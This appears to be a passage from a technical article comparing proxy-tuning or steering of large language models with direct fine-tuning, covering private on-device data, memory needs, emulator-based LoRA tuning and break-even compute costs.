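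Xie and colleagues describe direct tuning as an upper bound, and they ran it with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. For Qwen3-14B, the few-call method closes 94% of the gap to full fine-tuning but 151% of the gap to LoRA. Full fine-tuning is the better reference here because the 14B LoRA model scores 89.7%, less than the fully tuned 8B model, which suggests that the LoRA settings were poor.

It is less clear how much the large model's own outputs contribute to training the expert. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, with 8,551 training examples, the method worked well with only two calls to the large model. A Gaussian process can't learn much about a 13B model from two examples. Xie and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian process captures the broad structure of the outputs and that the added noise makes the expert more robust. Alternatively, most of the benefit may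 come from training the expert inside the combination, even with a crude imitation of the large model.

They also tried the method on Qwen-Plus, a closed model whose API returned only the five most probable tokens. The test had 275 questions on whether one passage implies another. Qwen-Plus alone got 250 right, Qwen-Plus with ten worked examples in its prompt got 252, the 14B expert alone got 254, and Qwen-Plus with the expert got 257. Training took only 31 API calls. The combination's lead of three to seven questions could easily be chance, and there is no tuned Qwen-Plus to compare it with. The results on open models are much stronger evidence for the method.

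### Private data on a device

A phone may hold data, such as messages or medical notes, that would make a language model more useful to its owner but that the owner doesn't want to upload. The large model is too big to run on the phone, but the phone can tune a small model on the data and then combine the small model's predictions with those of the large model on a server.

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) examines this case and finds that plain proxy-tuning can do worse than either the large model or the small expert alone when the two models learned very different things in pretraining. The remedy is to tune the small model with guidance from a third, intermediate model, so that tuning requires no access to the large model. Compared with plain proxy-tuning, this raised accuracy by up to 5% on topic classification and question answering. In language modeling,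 it lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 6 points.

The steered model can get a question wrong even when the large model and the small expert both get it right. In an invented example with two possible answers, the large model gives the right one a probability of 60%, the small expert 70% and the small anti-expert 80%. The odds in favor of the right answer are then 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The steered odds are 1.5 × 2.33 ÷ 4, or 0.875, so the steered model gives the right answer a probability of only 47% and picks the wrong one. This happens because tuning made the small model a little less confident in the right answer, and the subtraction passes only that change to the large model, whose 60% was too low to stay above 50% afterward.

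When the small expert does better alone, the phone doesn't need the server. Running the expert alone also protects more of the user's privacy. Steering keeps the training data on the phone but sends the prompt and the answer so far to the server, because the large model has to read them. That may be acceptable for a question about the news, but probably not for one about a diagnosis.

The user can't upload the data to train a reference, but an evaluator can take a public dataset, treat it as private, and tune a large open model on all of it. *FedProxy* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for data that several organizations hold and can't share. The owner of the large model compresses it into a small one, the organizations tune the small model together without pooling their data, and the owner transfers what it learned back to the large model. The reference is centralized tuning, in which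 one party has everyone's data. Nobody could train that reference in a real deployment, so the comparison measures how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart.

### Too little memory

Training takes more memory than generating text. A 70B model occupies 140 GB if each weight takes 16 bits. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two 32-bit numbers for every weight it updates, which adds 560 GB in full fine-tuning. Training also stores gradients, which indicate how each weight should change, and intermediate results called activations. LoRA trains so few weights that it avoids nearly all of the 560 GB, but it still needs the 140 GB for the model itself.

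Steering needs memory too, because all three models have to be loaded at once. A 70B model and two 7B models together have 168 GB of weights. Liu and colleagues ran their steering speed test with this combination on five A100s, graphics processors (GPUs) with up to 80 GB of memory each, and used four to tune the same 70B model with LoRA. Anyone with the hardware for the speed test could therefore have tuned the large model directly with LoRA. Memory would be an obstacle only for full fine-tuning, or for someone who gets the large model's outputs from a paid service and runs only the two small models.

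Reinforcement learning often keeps several copies of a model in memory. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that their method, RAST, cuts GPU memory and hardware requirements by up to half compared with training the large model. For a 14B model steered by a pair of 7B models, they estimate that RAST needs about 100 GB of memory, or two 80 GB GPUs.

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and some of the assumptions are doubtful. The estimate for direct training counts three copies of the model: the one in training, a frozen copy to measure how far it has moved, and a critic that predicts how well a solution will turn out. But the GRPO algorithm used here doesn't need a critic, so the weights for training a 32B model take 128 GB instead of 192 GB. The weights for generating text with that model and two 14B models take 120 GB, only 8 GB less. The estimate for direct training may also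 leave out some memory, because it allows 5 to 8 GB per GPU for gradients and several other items, while the gradients of a 32B model take 64 GB at 16 bits. Since counting a critic makes the estimate too high and the allowance for gradients may make it too low, only a measurement could settle how much memory RAST saves.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EMLoC*, reduce the memory for tuning without steering at all. Their method needs the large model's weights, but produces an ordinary tuned model that generates at full speed. It works in three stages:

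1. Replace each of the large model's weight matrices with the product of two thinner ones. The method chooses them so that the outputs change as little as possible on 64 examples from the task. The result is a compressed model, called an emulator.
2. Train LoRA matrices on the emulator in the usual way.
3. Correct the LoRA matrices and add them to the original large model.

The correction is needed because the LoRA matrices were trained with the emulator's weights. If W is an original matrix, W′ its compressed version and Λ the LoRA update, training produced good results with W′ + Λ, but the final model uses W + Λ. The method subtracts W − W′ from the update, though only for the inputs to which Λ responds, and it limits the size of the change. This adds only 0.1 to 0.6 points on three tests. Fitting the emulator to examples from the task helps more, adding as much as 4.6 points.

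Using an emulator of about 5 billion weights, Lin and colleagues needed less than 24 GB of memory to tune a 38B model that answers questions about images. Tuning it directly would take about 95 GB. But running the tuned model still takes about 76 GB for its weights at 16 bits, so a user who can run it without compression already has most of the memory needed to tune it directly.

The main comparison uses an 8B model from the same family, InternVL2.5, with direct LoRA tuning as the reference. The next table shows three specialized tests, which cover medical images (PMC-VQA), web pages (WebSRC) and food from around the world (WC-VQA).

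| Model and tuning | PMC-VQA | WebSRC | WC-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 50.6 | 84.8 | 48.6 |
| 8B, emulator at 50% of full size | 52.3 | 85.2 | 48.8 |
| 8B, emulator at 25% of full size | 51.6 | 79.6 | 46.2 |
| 8B, direct with compressed weights | 52.3 | 84.8 | 51.9 |
| 8B, direct | 52.9 | 87.4 | 53.4 |
| 38B, untuned | 52.5 | 79.0 | 53.6 |
| 38B, emulator | 57.0 | 82.1 | 56.8 |

The main 8B results include a directly tuned model as the reference but lack the untuned model's scores, which would serve as the floor. The 38B results include the untuned model but no directly tuned one. With the directly tuned 4B model as the floor, the half-size emulator closes 74% of the gap to the directly tuned 8B model on medical images, but only 15% on web pages and 4% on food.

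On web pages, the 38B model tuned through the emulator also scores 2.7 points below the directly tuned 4B model, which needs about as little memory to train. If direct tuning would make the 38B model at least as good as the tuned 8B one, the emulator closed at most 37% of the gap to direct tuning on this test. The 38B model does clearly better on the other two tests, so the method can be worthwhile, but comparing it only with the untuned model would have hidden the weak result on web pages. Lin and colleagues could probably have tuned the 38B model directly, since they used eight V100 GPUs, with at least 128 GB of memory in total, for another experiment in the same paper.

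Another option is to tune the large model directly with its weights compressed to 4 bits. An 8B model at 4 bits takes 4 GB, the same as the quarter-size emulator at 16 bits, and scores higher on all three tests. Lin and colleagues treat this compression as a separate technique that can be combined with theirs, since it also saves memory during generation. It may be the first thing to try for a user who only needs to fit training on a small GPU.

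### When direct tuning is possible but expensive

One obstacle to tuning the large model directly is training time, which Liu and colleagues measured on four A100s. Tuning the 70B model with LoRA took 459 hours for TriviaQA and 39 hours for GSM. Full fine-tuning of the 7B expert took 30 hours and 2.6 hours, about 15 times less.

Steering then costs more with every answer. The tuned 70B model generated 512 tokens in 55.7 seconds, and the steered one in 88.2. Across three combinations of prompt and answer length, the steered model took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long. With enough answers, the extra generation time uses up everything saved in training. The break-even point is

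(GPU-hours to tune the large model − GPU-hours to tune the expert) ÷ extra GPU-hours per answer.

A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so an hour on four A100s counts as four.

| | GSM | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA training, 70B | 157 GPU-hours | 1,836 GPU-hours |
| Full fine-tuning, 7B expert | 10 GPU-hours | 121 GPU-hours |
| Saved by training only the expert | 147 GPU-hours | 1,716 GPU-hours |
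| Length of an answer | 512 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Extra time per answer on five GPUs | 32.4 seconds | 0.54 seconds |
| Extra GPU time per answer | 162 GPU-seconds | 2.7 GPU-seconds |
| Break-even point | about 3,300 answers | about 2.3 million answers |

The two break-even points differ by a factor of about 700. Training on TriviaQA takes nearly 12 times as long, so skipping it saves more, and each short TriviaQA answer takes only a sixtieth as much extra time as a long GSM answer. At a thousand questions a day, a tutoring service that answers word problems would pass the GSM break-even point within four days, while a trivia service would take more than six years to pass the one for TriviaQA.

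At 13B there is much less training time to save, because LoRA training on GSM takes only 3.8 hours. The extra generation time cancels the saving from training only the expert after about 700 answers of 512 tokens, so a single run through the 1,319 GSM test questions with answers of that length would take more time than it saved.

All these figures assume that the models generate one answer at a time, run one after another on the same GPUs, and occupy five GPUs at 70B whether or not steering is on. The tuned model's weights fit on two GPUs and the steered model's on three. If each ran on that minimum and the timings stayed the same, steering would add 153 GPU-seconds per answer instead of 162.

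Several other assumptions matter more:

- Answers to word problems are often shorter than 512 tokens. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, the steered 32B model's GSM solutions averaged about 300. At that length, the break-even point rises to about 5,600 answers.
- Most services generate many answers at once, which spreads the cost of each step over the whole batch. If a batch of 16 took no longer than a single answer, the break-even point for GSM would rise to about 52,000 answers.
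- Running the three models at the same time on separate GPUs removes most of the delay but not the cost. In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues matched the speed of a tuned model this way, with three GPUs instead of one. That triples the GPU-hours, whereas running the models in turn on one GPU multiplied them by about 2.4 at 13B.
- A search for good settings multiplies the training cost of both routes. With five runs each, the break-even point for GSM would be about 16,000 answers.

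The training times may be unnecessarily long. The 70B model took 9.4 seconds per example on TriviaQA and 9.5 on GSM, although a trivia answer is a few words and a GSM solution is a paragraph. The 7B expert took 0.62 seconds per example on both. The similar times would make sense if the training program padded every example to the same length with empty tokens. Packing several short examples together avoids that waste. If packing made both models train ten times faster, both break-even points would fall by a factor of ten, to about 330 answers for GSM and 230,000 for TriviaQA.

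A user can also pay a company to tune an open model instead of owning or renting the GPUs. Some of these companies charge by the amount of training text. If a GSM example averages 200 tokens, two passes through the 7,473 problems come to about 3 million tokens. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, tuning the 70B model would cost $30. At $2 per GPU-hour, also invented, training the expert would cost $21 and each steered answer an extra 9 cents. Direct tuning would be cheaper after about 100 answers, if the company supports a model of that size and doesn't charge extra to run it.

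If someone has already released a model, the compute used to train it no longer counts in the comparison. Steering therefore starts with a larger advantage when the expert is already available but a tuned large model is not. When a tuned large model is available, such as Llama-2-70B-Chat, steering uses more compute from the first answer. The break-even calculation also assumes that the two methods work equally well, but on these two tasks the 70B LoRA models were more accurate than the steered ones. An evaluator has even less reason to leave out the LoRA models, since the GSM reference took less than two days to train on four GPUs and nobody needs to train it again.
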